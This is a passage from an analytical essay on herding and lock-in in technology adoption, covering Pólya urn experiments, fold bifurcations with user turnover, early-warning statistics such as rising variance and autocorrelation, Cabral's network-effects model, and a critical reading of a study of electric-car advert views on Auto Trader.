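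The solo answers provide an estimate of how many people were guessing. Mori and colleagues assume that people who know the answer always get it right, while the others, whom they call herders, are right half the time. If 60% answer correctly alone, 80% must be herders. They then subtract the knowledgeable participants' contribution to find how herders respond to earlier answers. In the 2011 experiment, when a fraction x of all previous participants had chosen an option, a herder chose it with a probability of about

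h(x) = ½ + 0.38 tanh(3.8(x − ½)),

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. With 60% of predecessors in favour, a herder agrees about 64% of the time, and with 75% in favour about 78% of the time. Even a unanimous majority persuades only about 86%.

If p is the proportion of herders, the response function for correct answers is f(x) = (1 − p) + p·h(x). When everybody is a herder, this curve crosses the diagonal at about 18%, 50% and 82%. The outer two equilibria are stable, so a group can settle on either answer. As p falls, the curve rises, because more people know the answer regardless of what others chose. At p = 93.4%, the curve just touches the diagonal where about 35% of answers are correct, and for smaller p the only equilibrium left has a correct majority. This qualitative change in long-run behaviour, which physicists call a phase transition, is a fold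 with the difficulty of the question as the control parameter.

The data are consistent with this. When the 2011 students answered alone, 125 of the 240 sequences of answers ended with between 35% and 65% correct. When they saw all earlier answers, only 27 did, and the rest moved towards one extreme or the other. Of the 43 sequences for the hardest usable questions, which about half the group answered correctly alone, 16 ended with a wrong majority. None of the 46 sequences for questions that at least three-quarters answered correctly alone ended that way.

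It is less certain that those wrong majorities would last. Mori and colleagues examined how the variance of the share, across questions of similar difficulty, fell as more people answered. It fell faster than 1/t for easy questions, but for the hardest it fell only as t to the power −0.09 in both experiments. Such a slow decline would be expected if different sequences were heading for different equilibria, but groups of 31 and 52 people are too small to distinguish a permanent split from very slow convergence. The figure of 93.4% comes from a simulation of a million participants based on the fitted curve, and Mori and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion relies heavily on it.

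In a later experiment, the researchers controlled what each participant knew. Hino, Irie and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment*, had 307 students guess which of two urns had been chosen at random. Each student saw the number of earlier guesses for each urn and the colour of one ball from the chosen urn. The colour indicated the correct urn with a known probability of 5/9, 6/9, 7/9 or 8/9. The researchers ran 200 sequences of guesses at each of the first three probabilities and 400 at 8/9, with average lengths of between 54 and 63 people.

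The measured response function again changed shape with the quality of private information. When private signals were right 5/9 of the time, the curve crossed the diagonal three times, so there were two stable equilibria. At 6/9 it appeared to touch the diagonal. At 7/9 and 8/9 there seemed to be only one stable equilibrium, with most people correct. The error bars are large, especially at 7/9, where the curve runs close to the diagonal. Hino and colleagues estimate that they would need about 1,600 sequences at 8/9, four times as many as they had, to establish that there is only one stable equilibrium.

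The result still counts against the simplest theory of information cascades, in which people ignore their own information once one option leads by two. That theory, like Arthur's model, is a random walk with absorbing barriers, so a wrong majority can become permanent unless private signals are perfect. The probability of this is 20% at a signal quality of 6/9 and 1.5% at 8/9. The measured curves suggest instead that every wrong majority eventually corrects itself if private information is good enough.

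### How correlations decay at the transition

To detect the transition, Hino and colleagues compared later choices in sequences whose first participant was right with those in sequences whose first participant was wrong. The difference in the probability of a correct choice, C(t), measures how much the first choice still matters t choices later. C(t) falls to zero if there is one stable equilibrium but approaches a positive value if there are two, because the first choice then affects which one the group reaches. In the experiment, C(t) stayed around 0.25 for the two weaker signals and fell to small values for the two stronger ones, but the data were too noisy to tell whether it was approaching zero.

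Mori and Hisakado derived how fast C(t) should approach its final value. Away from the transition, the deviation from that value shrinks as t to the power −(1 − f′(z)), which is the ageing formula with f′(z) taken as the steepest slope at a stable equilibrium. At the transition, that slope is 1 and the formula gives no decay, so the rate depends on the curvature of f. Where the curve touches the diagonal from above, as in the quiz, the gap between them is proportional to y², and the deviation shrinks only as 1/ln t. If the two options are perfectly symmetrical, the gap is proportional to y³ and the deviation shrinks as 1/√(ln t).

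The logarithmic rates are very slow. Between a thousand and a million adoptions, a deviation shrinks by a factor of about 32 if f′(z) = 0.5, but only by half at a touchpoint and by less than a third in the symmetrical case. Mori and Hisakado derived the logarithmic rates from an approximate argument and checked them numerically.

The symmetrical case also involves a different kind of transition. As feedback between two equally good options strengthens, the equilibrium at 50% splits into two that gradually move apart, whereas in a fold the new equilibrium appears at a distance from the old one. *Two kinds of Phase transitions in a Voting model* (2012) reports simulations of a symmetrical case in which the split happens when about half of the voters are herders, where the slope at 50% reaches 1. It also finds that convergence becomes slower than for independent votes when the proportion of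 herders passes about a quarter, where the slope reaches 0.5. This slower fall in variance begins halfway to the split, so an observer who could compare many similar markets might use it as an early sign.

Nakayama and Mori (2020), in *Universal function of the non-equilibrium phase transition of nonlinear Pólya urn*, express the same slowing as a correlation length, 1/(1 − f′(z)), measured in ln t, the natural time scale for an urn. This length grows without limit as the slope f′(z) approaches 1, which is critical slowing down. They also show that the change from one equilibrium to two is hard to observe. In exact numerical calculations for a million draws, the change looked gradual, and they could locate it only by rescaling the results for different parameter values onto a common curve.

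### When a worse option keeps its majority

The quiz shows that people can settle on a wrong answer when hardly anybody knows the right one, but such cases may be rare. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed experiments in which early information heavily favoured an inferior option, and found that the better option gained ground in each. He also ran his own experiment, in which 3,500 people answered seven questions, mostly of taste. He gave the less attractive option a fictitious head start of about 110 choices to 10, but it lost its majority every time.

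Gelastopoulos, van de Rijt and colleagues asked what distinguishes such cases from those in which the inferior option stays ahead. They reserve "lock-in" for a lasting majority in favour of the option that people would find less appealing without social influence. This definition is stricter than most, and it rules out lock-in between two equally good technologies.

Their answer depends on how f behaves at 50%. Let d be the difference between the probabilities of choosing the better and the worse option when both are equally popular. The worse option then attracts (1 − d)/2 of choices. Some people follow whichever option is ahead, however narrowly, so the probability of choosing an option may jump as it gains a majority. Gelastopoulos and colleagues call the size of this jump, M, the marginal majority effect. When the worse option moves just ahead, the probability of choosing it becomes ½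 + (M − d)/2. If M is larger than d, this probability exceeds ½, so the curve lies above the diagonal just to the right of 50%. Since f stays below 1, the curve must cross below the diagonal further right, and that crossing is a stable equilibrium in which the worse option has a majority.

The condition M > d is sufficient but not necessary, since a steep continuous curve can also create such an equilibrium. Across 57 questions from three experiments, the less appealing option finished with a majority in at least one run for 27 of the 28 questions where M exceeded d, and for only 5 of the other 29.

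This evidence has some weaknesses. The main analysis uses the same data to estimate the curves and to check the outcomes, although Gelastopoulos and colleagues obtained similar results when they used separate data for each. In the experiment that produced most of the lock-ins (19 out of 20 questions), participants learned only whether Democrats or Republicans were more supportive of a statement, not by how much, which forces the response function to have a step. A majority at the end of a run of 100 people also may not be permanent. Because an urn's proportions change more slowly as it grows, a mistake that is being corrected can look much like one that will last, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues accept that some of their apparent lock-ins might have reversed in longer runs.

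Their result implies that lock-in can occur with only a narrow lead. A flat curve with a jump can have a stable equilibrium at 55%, which may be as durable as a near-monopoly. A website's designer could also have some influence over the outcome, because displaying only a "most popular" label should produce a larger jump than displaying the full percentages. However, van de Rijt's participants showed a sharp rise near 50% even when they saw only the raw counts.

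### Fixed and changing response functions

If the response function is fixed and the two technologies are equally attractive, swapping the colours of all the balls leaves the variance and autocorrelation of the record unchanged, so these indicators cannot show which technology will win. The slowing of the share doesn't help either, since it happens whichever technology is ahead. The share itself does help predict the winner. A theorem that Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote implies that, with β = 2, a technology that leads by 610 adopters to 590 has about an 84% chance of becoming the sole winner. But this forecast depends on knowing β, just as a forecast in Arthur's model depends on knowing the payoffs.

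A changing response function is another matter. In the quiz, imagine a group that has settled on a wrong answer while the correct one slowly becomes common knowledge. The fitted curve implies the following values at the lower equilibrium:

| Proportion of herders | Share answering correctly | Slope f′(z) | Growth in answers needed to halve a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 0.43 | 3.4 times |
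| 97% | 23% | 0.57 | 4.9 times |
| 95% | 27% | 0.70 | about 10 times |
| 94% | 30% | 0.81 | about 40 times |
| 93.4% | 35% | 1 | no fixed multiple |

If the response function were fixed, the last column would stay constant as the urn aged. Its increase is therefore not an effect of ageing but a warning that the equilibrium is about to disappear. So an urn can have its own critical point, and the claim that urn processes never give warning is true only while the response function stays the same.

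The warning may take too long to observe to be useful. At 94% herders, a group with 1,000 answers would need to grow to about 40,000, with the curve unchanged, to show a single halving. The shift that follows the fold is also slow. If the proportion of herders falls to 90%, a wrong majority can no longer sustain itself. Yet a group with 50 answers, a quarter of them correct, would on average need more than 150,000 answers before half were correct, because every early mistake remains in the count. An abrupt shift requires old choices to stop counting, as they do when users choose again or leave.

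## A fold bifurcation in an adoption model with turnover

Most users of a technology can choose again when they renew a subscription, replace a car or move to another app, and their old choice then stops counting towards the share. With this turnover, a fold produces an abrupt shift, and the slowing that precedes it is no longer confounded with ageing.

### Replacing adopters with users

Take a large population in which each user chooses again once per unit of time on average, at random moments. In a short interval dt, a fraction dt of the users reconsider. Of these, a fraction x were using the new technology before and a fraction f(x) choose it now, so the share changes by (f(x) − x)dt. In other words,

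dx/dt = f(x) − x.

The urn's drift had the same numerator, but divided by the number of adoptions so far. The two models therefore have the same equilibria, and the same ones are stable. The difference is that the pull towards an equilibrium no longer weakens with age. Near a stable equilibrium z, a small deviation shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), where the recovery rate is

k = 1 − f′(z).

This rate changes only if the response function changes. One unit of time in this model has the same effect as multiplying an urn's total by e, or about 2.7.

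### A worked example

The following example is an original calculation with illustrative numbers, not a model fitted to data. Nine choices in ten follow an urn rule with squared feedback, in which the odds of choosing the new technology are a·x² to (1 − x)². The number a is the technology's advantage, and the two technologies are equally attractive when a = 1. The tenth choice is random. This gives

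f(x) = 0.9·a·x²/(a·x² + (1 − x)²) + 0.05.

Physicists who study opinion dynamics divide choices in the same way. In the models of *Universality of noise-induced transitions in nonlinear voter models* (2025), an agent picks a state at random with a fixed probability and otherwise follows its neighbours.

Setting f(x) = x and solving for a gives every equilibrium without a numerical search:

a = (x − 0.05)(1 − x)² / ((0.95 − x)x²).

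At an equilibrium, the slope of the curve is (20/9)(1 − 0.0475/(x(1 − x))). Suppose the new technology starts as a niche product and a slowly rises, because its price falls or its quality improves. The low equilibrium then changes as follows:

| Advantage a | Low equilibrium | Unstable equilibrium | Recovery rate k | Time to halve a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 50% | 0.89 | 0.8 |
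| 4.0 | 7.0% | 15.1% | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 4.69 | 8.5% | 10.9% | 0.134 | 5.2 |

The share rises by only about three percentage points over this range, so a chart of adoption would show little change. Meanwhile, the distance to the unstable equilibrium shrinks from 45 points to 2.4. At a = 4.78 the two equilibria meet at a share of about 9.5% and vanish, leaving only the one at about 95%.

Returning a to 4.7 does not restore the old state. By symmetry, the upper equilibrium survives until a falls to 1/4.78, or about 0.21, where the new technology's disadvantage is as large as the advantage that caused the shift. The share then drops back to about 5%.

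The move to 95% is abrupt but still takes time. If a rises to 5 and stays there, the share takes about 11 units of time to climb from 10% to 50%, and it spends 8 of them below 15%. During those 8 units the shift is still easy to stop, because restoring a = 4.0 puts the unstable equilibrium back at 15.1%, above the current share. Lenton and colleagues say more generally that a large and fast enough intervention, such as withdrawing key policy support, may be able to halt self-propelling change.

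With turnover, chance can still decide which technology dominates. When a = 1 and the population starts evenly split, a small accidental lead grows by a factor of e^(0.8t) and takes the share towards 5% or 95%. A fold can later eliminate the state that the population reached by chance.

### The square-root law

The recovery rate in the table falls slowly at first and then quickly. This pattern follows from the geometry of a fold and does not depend on the particular curve. Let x_c and a_c be the share and the advantage at the fold, and write y = x − x_c and m = a_c − a, so that m is the remaining distance to the fold. At the fold the drift f(x) − x is zero, and so is its slope. The first terms left in its expansion are a linear one in m and a quadratic one in y:

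dy/dt ≈ −p·m + q·y².

Here p is the rate at which the drift increases with a, and q is half the curvature of f. Up to scaling, this is the normal form of the fold, the simplest equation that has one. For positive m, its equilibria are y = −√(pm/q), which is stable, and y = +√(pm/q), which is unstable. The slope of the drift is 2qy, so at the stable equilibrium the recovery rate is

k = 2√(pqm).

In the example, p is about 0.0090 and q about 5.7, so k ≈ 0.455·√(4.78 − a). The recovery rate halves only after a has covered three-quarters of the remaining distance to the fold. The square-root law generally holds only near the fold, but in this example it happens to be accurate to within 1% from a = 1 up to the fold.

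The same scaling appears in a very different social model. In *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network dynamical system* (2022), simulated recovery rates near a fold were about 0.2*d*^0.51, where *d* is the distance to the fold.

Squaring the law makes k² proportional to m. If the advantage rises steadily, k² therefore falls linearly with time, and an observer can estimate when the fold will come by extending the line to zero. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) build a forecast on this principle in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*. In the worked example, a line through the values of k² at a = 1 and a = 4.0 reaches zero at a = 4.77, close to the true value of 4.78. Real forecasts will rarely be this accurate, because the observer has to estimate k from noisy data and the trend may not continue.

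### Variance and autocorrelation

Suppose the disturbances to the share are independent from one moment to the next and have a fixed strength s, so that in a short interval dt they add s²·dt to the variance of y. Over the same interval, recovery shrinks each deviation by a factor of 1 − k·dt and so removes about 2k·dt of the existing variance V. The two effects balance when 2kV = s², which gives

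variance = s²/(2k).

To find the autocorrelation, suppose the deviation is y now. One unit of time later, recovery has reduced it to y·e^(−k) on average, and the disturbances that arrived in between are unrelated to y. The correlation between observations one unit apart is therefore

autocorrelation = e^(−k).

*Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems* (Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues, 2026) gives both formulas as the usual basis for early-warning indicators. In the worked example, the autocorrelation is 0.41 at a = 1, 0.67 at a = 4.0 and 0.87 at a = 4.69. The variance at a = 4.69 is 6.6 times its value at a = 1.

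Autocorrelation is the safer of the two indicators because its formula does not include s. Variance also rises if the shocks become larger. Shocks can grow without any outside change, because N users choosing independently generate noise with s² = 2x(1 − x)/N, which increases by 56% as the share rises from 5.3% to 8.5%. If this were the only source of noise, the variance would rise about tenfold, and slower recovery would account for only part of the increase. In a population of a million users, such noise moves the share by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, so shocks that hit many users at once probably matter more.

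Laboratory populations behave roughly as the formulas predict. *Early warning signals* (2013) describes an experiment with yeast that grow poorly at low density, which gives the population a fold bifurcation. As the experimenters reduced the density towards the fold, the population recovered more slowly, and its variance and autocorrelation increased.

### What happens without random choices

The fold in this example depends on the one choice in ten that is random. Without those choices, the response function becomes

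f(x) = a·x²/(a·x² + (1 − x)²).

Now f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, so x = 0 and x = 1 are absorbing states. Nobody adopts the new technology when it has no users, or leaves it once everybody uses it. The only other equilibrium is unstable and lies at x = 1/(1 + a). As a rises, this equilibrium moves towards zero but never reaches it, so the equilibrium at zero survives at every finite a and no fold occurs. The slope of f at zero is also zero for every a, so the recovery rate stays at 1 and gives no warning.

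The population still becomes easier to tip as a increases. A campaign would have to bring the share above 17% at a = 4.78, but only above 1% at a = 99. However, an observer who tracked the share's recovery from small shocks would see no change.

*Analytical and numerical study of the non-linear noisy voter model* (2018) draws the same distinction in its survey of earlier work. Variants of the voter model that only make imitation nonlinear keep the two absorbing states, whereas the noisy voter model adds spontaneous switching. In the worked example, the share of random choices also determines where the fold lies. If 1% of choices are random instead of 10%, the low equilibrium lasts until a is about 50. If more than half are random, each a has only one equilibrium, and adoption rises smoothly with a.

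The shift caused by a fold can also be irreversible if no one is left to reverse it. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) models two opinions, one of them backed by a committed minority. When this minority exceeds a critical size, a fold removes the state in which most people hold the other opinion, and the population moves to consensus. Shrinking the minority afterwards doesn't reverse the change, because no one who holds the other opinion remains to sway people back. Similarly, a technology that has lost its users can regain them only if some people keep trying it.

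### The same curve in an urn

Suppose an urn uses the response function with random choices, and *a* rises past 4.78 when there have been a million adoptions, 10% of them of the new technology. The low equilibrium vanishes, just as it does with turnover. But the 900,000 adoptions of the old technology still count, so even if every later adopter chose the new one, it would take 800,000 more adoptions to reach 50%.

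The actual number is far larger, because most newcomers choose the old technology at first. One unit of time with turnover corresponds to multiplying the urn's total by e, so the 11 units needed at a = 5 multiply it by e¹¹, or about 60,000. The urn would need about 60 billion adoptions. Even at a = 10, the total has to grow almost sevenfold.

An urn's share therefore changes slowly after a fold, and an observer could easily miss that the fold had occurred. The choices of new adopters are more informative. At a = 10 and a share of 10%, about 15% of them choose the new technology, and this fraction keeps rising. Sales figures are closer to f(x) than figures for all adoptions to date, which mostly reflect earlier choices.

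### Noise can act before the fold

The variance formula predicts that fluctuations grow without limit as k approaches zero, but in practice a fluctuation carries the population across the unstable equilibrium before k reaches zero. This is called noise-induced tipping. It becomes much more likely near the fold because the stable and unstable equilibria are closer together and the pull back to the stable one is weaker.

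The average wait for such a crossing grows roughly exponentially with k³/s², so it is extremely sensitive to both k and s. At a = 1, s = 0.005 produces typical swings of about 0.4 percentage points. With that s in the worked example, the average wait is about 600,000 units of time at a = 4.4, about 800 at a = 4.6 and about 150 at a = 4.69. Doubling s cuts the wait at a = 4.4 to about 300. A population with moderate noise and a slowly rising advantage would probably tip somewhat before a = 4.78.

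The approximations behind these waiting times break down close to the fold. *Early-warning indicators in the dynamic regime* (2016) compares the best-known one, Kramers' formula, with a more exact calculation for a simulated monsoon. The two agree well until the system is near the fold, where Kramers' formula fails. The paper also finds that stronger noise makes escape more likely farther from the fold.

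Noise can move a population between two stable states even if conditions do not change. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) notes that the system is not approaching a bifurcation in such cases, which is why the value of early-warning indicators for them is disputed. The indicators may show that a state is weakly stable, but they cannot be used to predict when an unusually large shock will arrive.

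### Too little time to measure

The recovery rate k is hard to estimate from a short record. Its standard error is about √(2k/T) for a record of length T, and more frequent sampling hardly reduces it. Distinguishing k = 0.40 from k = 0.134 by two standard errors would take about 60 units of time at each of the two values of a. One unit is the average interval between a user's choices, so 60 units is five years for a subscription that users reconsider every month and 600 years for a car that owners replace every ten years.

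Rapid change in the control parameter makes this worse. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, tested this in a metre-long air duct with an electrically heated wire mesh. When they increased the heating slowly, the air began to oscillate loudly at about 600 watts. They then raised the voltage at different speeds and measured how long before the onset each indicator gave a warning. The warning time from autocorrelation fell as an inverse power of the speed, and they conclude that at very fast rates it may be too short to act on. Variance was less useful because it began to rise almost at the onset. The duct's transition is a Hopf bifurcation, in which a steady state gives way to oscillation, so the exact relationship need not hold for a fold.

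Faster change also moves the shift further past the threshold. In the fastest of the three ramps that Pavithran and Sujith compare directly, oscillation began about 470 watts past the threshold. For a fold, Suerhoff and colleagues cite a standard law in which the delay in time is proportional to the speed of the control parameter raised to the power −1/3. A parameter that moves eight times faster halves the delay but overshoots the fold four times as far. In the worked example, if a rises by 0.01 per unit of time, the share takes off about 30 units of time after the fold, when a is near 5.1, so an estimate of the critical value based on the date of the jump would be too high.

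### Slowing without a fold, and folds without visible slowing

Recovery also slows before other bifurcations, including some that lead only to gradual change. *Early warning of critical transitions* (Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues, 2026) studies the pitchfork bifurcation, in which an equilibrium loses stability where two symmetrical branches of equilibria meet it. In the supercritical form, two new stable states grow smoothly out of the old one, as in the symmetrical voting model. In the subcritical form, the system can jump to a distant state. The usual indicators respond the same way to both forms because they measure only the linear rate of return to the equilibrium.

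Sanders and colleagues try to separate the two by also estimating a cubic term from the data. On simulated records, this works better when the record is longer, the bifurcation is closer and the noise is stronger, but noise is also more likely to tip a subcritical system early under these conditions.

The way the recovery rate k falls can also help distinguish a fold from a pitchfork. In the normal forms that Kuehn (2011) analyses in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, k is proportional to the distance from a pitchfork, but to the square root of the distance from a fold. A plot of k against the control parameter would therefore be straight near a pitchfork and bend downwards near a fold. Telling them apart requires good estimates of k at several distances, which social data are unlikely to provide.

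An approaching fold can also be hard to see when the data mix the critical variable with unrelated, stable fluctuations, a case that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) study in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*. Suppose that in the worked example these fluctuations have ten times the variance of the share at a = 1. By a = 4.69, the total variance has risen by only about 50%, while the variance of the share alone has risen by 560%. The signal still appears, but much closer to the fold, and Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that an observer who ignores the mixture will think the system is further from tipping than it is. A national adoption figure could have this problem if only one industry were near a fold.

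Variance and autocorrelation can also fall before a transition. Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describes transitions in which a changing condition narrows the range of states around the equilibrium. This strengthens the pull towards the equilibrium, which lowers both indicators. Stable or falling indicators are therefore poor evidence that no transition is near.

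### Cabral's model of network effects

Economists have published adoption models with the same kind of fold. Cabral's *On the adoption of innovations with 'network' externalities* (1990) showed that adoption can be discontinuous when a technology's value depends strongly on how many others use it. Cabral restated and extended the argument in a later chapter, *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*.

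Potential users differ in how much they value the technology. A user of type θ receives a benefit of θ(1 − λ + λn), where n is the fraction of people who have adopted and λ is the strength of the network effect. The cost c falls over time. At any moment, the marginal adopter just breaks even and everyone with a higher θ adopts. If F(θ) is the fraction of people whose type is below θ, then n = 1 − F(θ), and the marginal adopter satisfies

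c = θ(1 − λF(θ)).

When λ is small, the right-hand side always increases with θ, so each cost corresponds to one level of adoption. When λ is large, it decreases over part of the range of θ, so some costs correspond to three levels. In Cabral's example, types are normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and adoption is smooth at λ = 0.25 but jumps at λ = 0.5.

Solving his equation numerically puts the boundary at about λ = 0.38. At λ = 0.5, adoption rises gradually to 10% as the cost falls to about 3.45, and then the low equilibrium vanishes and adoption jumps to 92%. If adopters could leave as freely as they join, adoption would fall gradually to 67% as the cost rose to about 3.81, and then collapse to less than 1%.

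Cabral rules out this return path by assuming that adoption is irreversible. Adoption in his model still jumps, rather than changing gradually as it would in an urn, because people who have declined the technology can reconsider at any time.

In other models, adoption can fall again after it has risen. In *Monopoly Market with Externality*, customers decide whether to buy in each period after seeing what others did in the previous one. The number of buyers jumps at one price when the price is rising and at a different price when it is falling. *Heterogeneity and Increasing Returns May Drive Socio-Economic Transitions* (2007) finds a similar hysteresis loop when social influence is strong relative to the spread in what people are willing to pay.

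Diversity among users also matters in Cabral's model. He proves that, for any given strength of network effect, adoption jumps only if the spread of types is small enough, because similar users reach their thresholds at nearly the same time. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) attributes a related result to the sociologist Mark Granovetter. In his threshold model, a small change in the distribution of thresholds can turn almost no adoption into full adoption, even if average preferences stay the same. Surveys that report only average preferences could therefore miss an approaching fold.

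*The Economics of Networks* points out that a discontinuity in adoption would require infinite sales at one moment, and that rising marginal costs of production make the adoption path steep but continuous. Cabral obtains an S-shaped path by assuming that people observe the number of adopters with a short delay. But an S-shaped path is weak evidence of a fold, because word of mouth produces one without any network effect, and *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (2012) derives one from only varied preferences and a falling price.

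Cabral also proposes looking at how intensively people use the technology. If adopters differ and there is no network effect, average use declines from the start, since the keenest users join first. If the value comes entirely from the network, average use first rises and then falls. American data on fax machines fit the second pattern, with the number installed rising sharply around 1987 and pages per machine increasing before declining. Cabral treats this as only suggestive. The series is short, and fewer people shared each machine as machines became cheaper, which would lower pages per machine even if each person's use were still rising.

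### Urn and fold side by side

The following comparison uses an urn with a fixed response function and disturbances of constant size. An urn whose response function is changing can also approach a fold, as the quiz experiments suggested.

| | Urn with a fixed response function | Turnover model approaching a fold |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Every choice counts forever, so each new one matters less | Old choices stop counting at a steady rate |
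| Cause of the shift | Early chance events select one of several equilibria | A slow change in a control parameter removes the current equilibrium |
| Reversibility | There may be no changed condition to restore, and new choices must outweigh the accumulated old ones | The condition must go well past its earlier value, from 4.78 to 0.21 in the example |
| Variance | Falls as adoptions accumulate | Rises as s²/(2k) |
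| Autocorrelation | Rises towards 1 through ageing, if measured per adoption | Rises towards 1 as e^(−k) |

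## Looking for critical slowing down in the electric-car market

Slower recovery before a fold is easy to derive in a model, but few researchers have looked for it in the adoption of a real technology. Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, looked for it in records of the adverts people viewed on Auto Trader, the UK's largest online car marketplace. They found longer recoveries after shocks and rising autocorrelation and variance, which they took as signs that the dominance of petrol and diesel cars was becoming unstable. They call these indicators early opportunity signals rather than early warnings because they regard the shift to electric cars as desirable.

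### Reasons to expect two stable states

Autocorrelation and variance can rise for reasons unrelated to a fold, so Boulton and colleagues wanted separate evidence that the car market could tip. They relied mainly on Norway, where the market has already shifted to electric cars along an S-shaped path.

They also describe feedbacks that could sustain either state. Batteries become better and cheaper as factories make more of them. More electric cars encourage investment in charging points, which makes electric cars more convenient, while a shrinking combustion fleet would eventually cause fuel stations to close. Manufacturers that move their investment to electric models also reinforce the shift. Resistance from other manufacturers and from consumers keeps combustion cars dominant, and Lenton and colleagues add lobbying by incumbents and misinformation campaigns against electric cars.

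These feedbacks make two stable states plausible but don't guarantee them. In Cabral's model, for example, adoption rises smoothly if the network effect is weak. Boulton and colleagues assume that the response function for cars crosses the diagonal three times, but they do not estimate the function.

### What the advert views measure

The data give the car's price in each advert and the advert's daily views from the start of 2018 to July 2023. The variable analysed is the view share, the percentage of all advert views that went to fully electric cars. Only about 6% of the adverts on a given day were for new cars, so the results mainly concern the second-hand market.

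Views respond to news sooner than sales do, because people browse long before they buy a car. Yesterday's views also do not count towards today's share, so the view share has the rapid turnover that the fold model assumes. But someone can look at electric cars and then buy a diesel, so views do not measure adoption directly. And if dealers advertise more electric cars, people will probably view more of them even if their preferences have not changed.

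### Recovery after five shocks

The most direct test is to time how long the view share takes to return to its trend after a known disturbance. Five spikes rose at least three standard deviations above the trend. The first followed the government's announcement in February 2020 that it would ban new petrol cars from 2035, and the second followed its announcement in November 2020 that it would bring the ban forward to 2030. The third coincided with fuel shortages and panic buying in September 2021, and the last two with jumps in fuel prices in March and June 2022.

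For each spike, Boulton and colleagues counted the days until the share had fallen 75% of the way back to its lowest value in the preceding ten days. They used this measure because the early spikes collapsed too quickly for an exponential decay to fit well. From the second spike onwards, each recovery took longer than the one before, and the last took more than six times as long as the second. Boulton told Air Quality News that early spikes subsided in a few days and later ones lasted up to several weeks. He and his colleagues accept that they cannot assess the significance of a trend based on five events.

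The longer returns may also reflect longer shocks, because the announcements came first and the fuel crises later. An announcement is over in a day, whereas high fuel prices can last for weeks and keep drawing attention to electric cars. Boulton and colleagues argue that they control for differences between events by measuring each return relative to the size of its spike, but this does not control for how long the cause of the spike lasted.

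The figures are also hard to reconcile with a fold if we take them at face value. If recovery is exponential, a sixfold increase in return time means the recovery rate fell to a sixth of its earlier value. By the square-root law, the market would then have covered 97% of its remaining distance to the fold between November 2020 and June 2022 and, at a steady pace, would have reached it before the end of that June. Yet the earliest shift that Boulton and colleagues identify began in December 2022, and only in some price ranges. In 2023, electric cars still attracted just 7% of enquiries on the site.

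### Autocorrelation and variance in a moving window

Large identifiable shocks are rare, so the rest of the analysis uses ordinary daily fluctuations. The first step is to remove the trend, because a rising share makes successive days correlated even if every disturbance vanishes overnight. Suppose the share climbs steadily by two percentage points over two years, with independent daily noise of 0.3 points. The autocorrelation of the raw record is then about 0.79, even though the noise has none.

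Boulton and colleagues estimated the trend with a kernel smoother, in effect a 50-day moving average, and subtracted it from the data. A wide smoother leaves part of the trend in the data, but a narrow one follows the fluctuations and removes some of the slow recovery that the analysis is supposed to detect. Recoveries lasting several weeks are close to the 50-day width, so subtracting the trend may remove part of them.

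They then calculated the variance and day-to-day autocorrelation of the first two years of the detrended record. They repeated this for each two-year window, moving forward one day at a time, which gave 1,286 values of each indicator.

The study measured whether each indicator rose using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between the indicator and time. Across all pairs of values, τ is the fraction in which the later value is higher minus the fraction in which it is lower. A series that always rises has a τ of 1, one that always falls has a τ of −1, and one with no overall direction has a τ near 0. Autocorrelation had a τ of 0.758, so the later value was higher in about 88% of pairs. Variance had a τ of 0.885, or about 94% of pairs. Because τ depends only on order, an indicator that always rises has a τ of 1 whether it goes from 0.50 to 0.51 or from 0.5 to 0.9.

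Consecutive windows share all but one of their days, so the 1,286 values are far from independent. The whole record contains fewer than three non-overlapping two-year windows. Even random noise can then produce a large τ, so an ordinary significance test would be misleading.

Boulton and colleagues therefore shuffled the detrended daily values into random order 10,000 times, recalculated both indicators using the same windows, and counted how often the shuffled τ exceeded the real one. This happened in 1.6% of cases for autocorrelation and in fewer than 0.1% for variance. Both indicators also rose across a range of smoothing widths and window lengths.

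### Shifts in the cheaper price ranges

Cheaper electric cars should have matched the price of equivalent combustion cars sooner, so Boulton and colleagues expected some parts of the market to tip before others. They divided the adverts into price bands and examined those where a shift seemed visible. They dated the shifts with an algorithm that fits straight lines to short sections of a record and flags those with unusually steep slopes. The £10,000–£15,000 and £15,000–£20,000 bands appeared to tip from December 2022. Before the shift, autocorrelation had a τ of 0.536 in the lower band and 0.509 in the upper, and variance had a τ of 0.639 in the lower and 0.733 in the upper. Autocorrelation also came close to 1.

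Autocorrelation tended to rise for cars costing up to about £70,000, and variance tended to rise for those below £60,000. Most of these trends were not statistically significant, especially those in autocorrelation. The price bands chosen for closer study were the ones that already seemed to have tipped, so they are weak evidence that the indicators can identify a shift in advance.

A growing supply of used cars may also explain the upturn. Many electric cars bought new in 2020 were on three-year leases, and they began to reach the second-hand market in March 2023. Prices fell sharply, and Auto Trader found that three-year-old electric cars matched their combustion equivalents on price in several niches early that year. Boulton and colleagues think it plausible that the lower prices drove the upturn in views. But a sudden fall in price can cause a sudden rise in interest even if there is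 only one equilibrium at each price.

### The referees' objections

The journal publishes its reviews. Its page for the article links the March 2025 version to the October 2023 preprint, *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, and to reports on it by Lennart Baumgärtner and Gianluca Grimalda, the two reviewers named in the published article.

Baumgärtner objected that the preprint never defined a tipping point. New technologies often grow exponentially for decades along an S-shaped curve, so it was unclear what the term would add. Boulton and colleagues replied with a definition based on critical mass, the point at which one more adopter ultimately triggers adoption by most of the others. But critical mass is the unstable equilibrium, while the indicators are meant to detect an approaching fold. The two thresholds coincide only at the fold.

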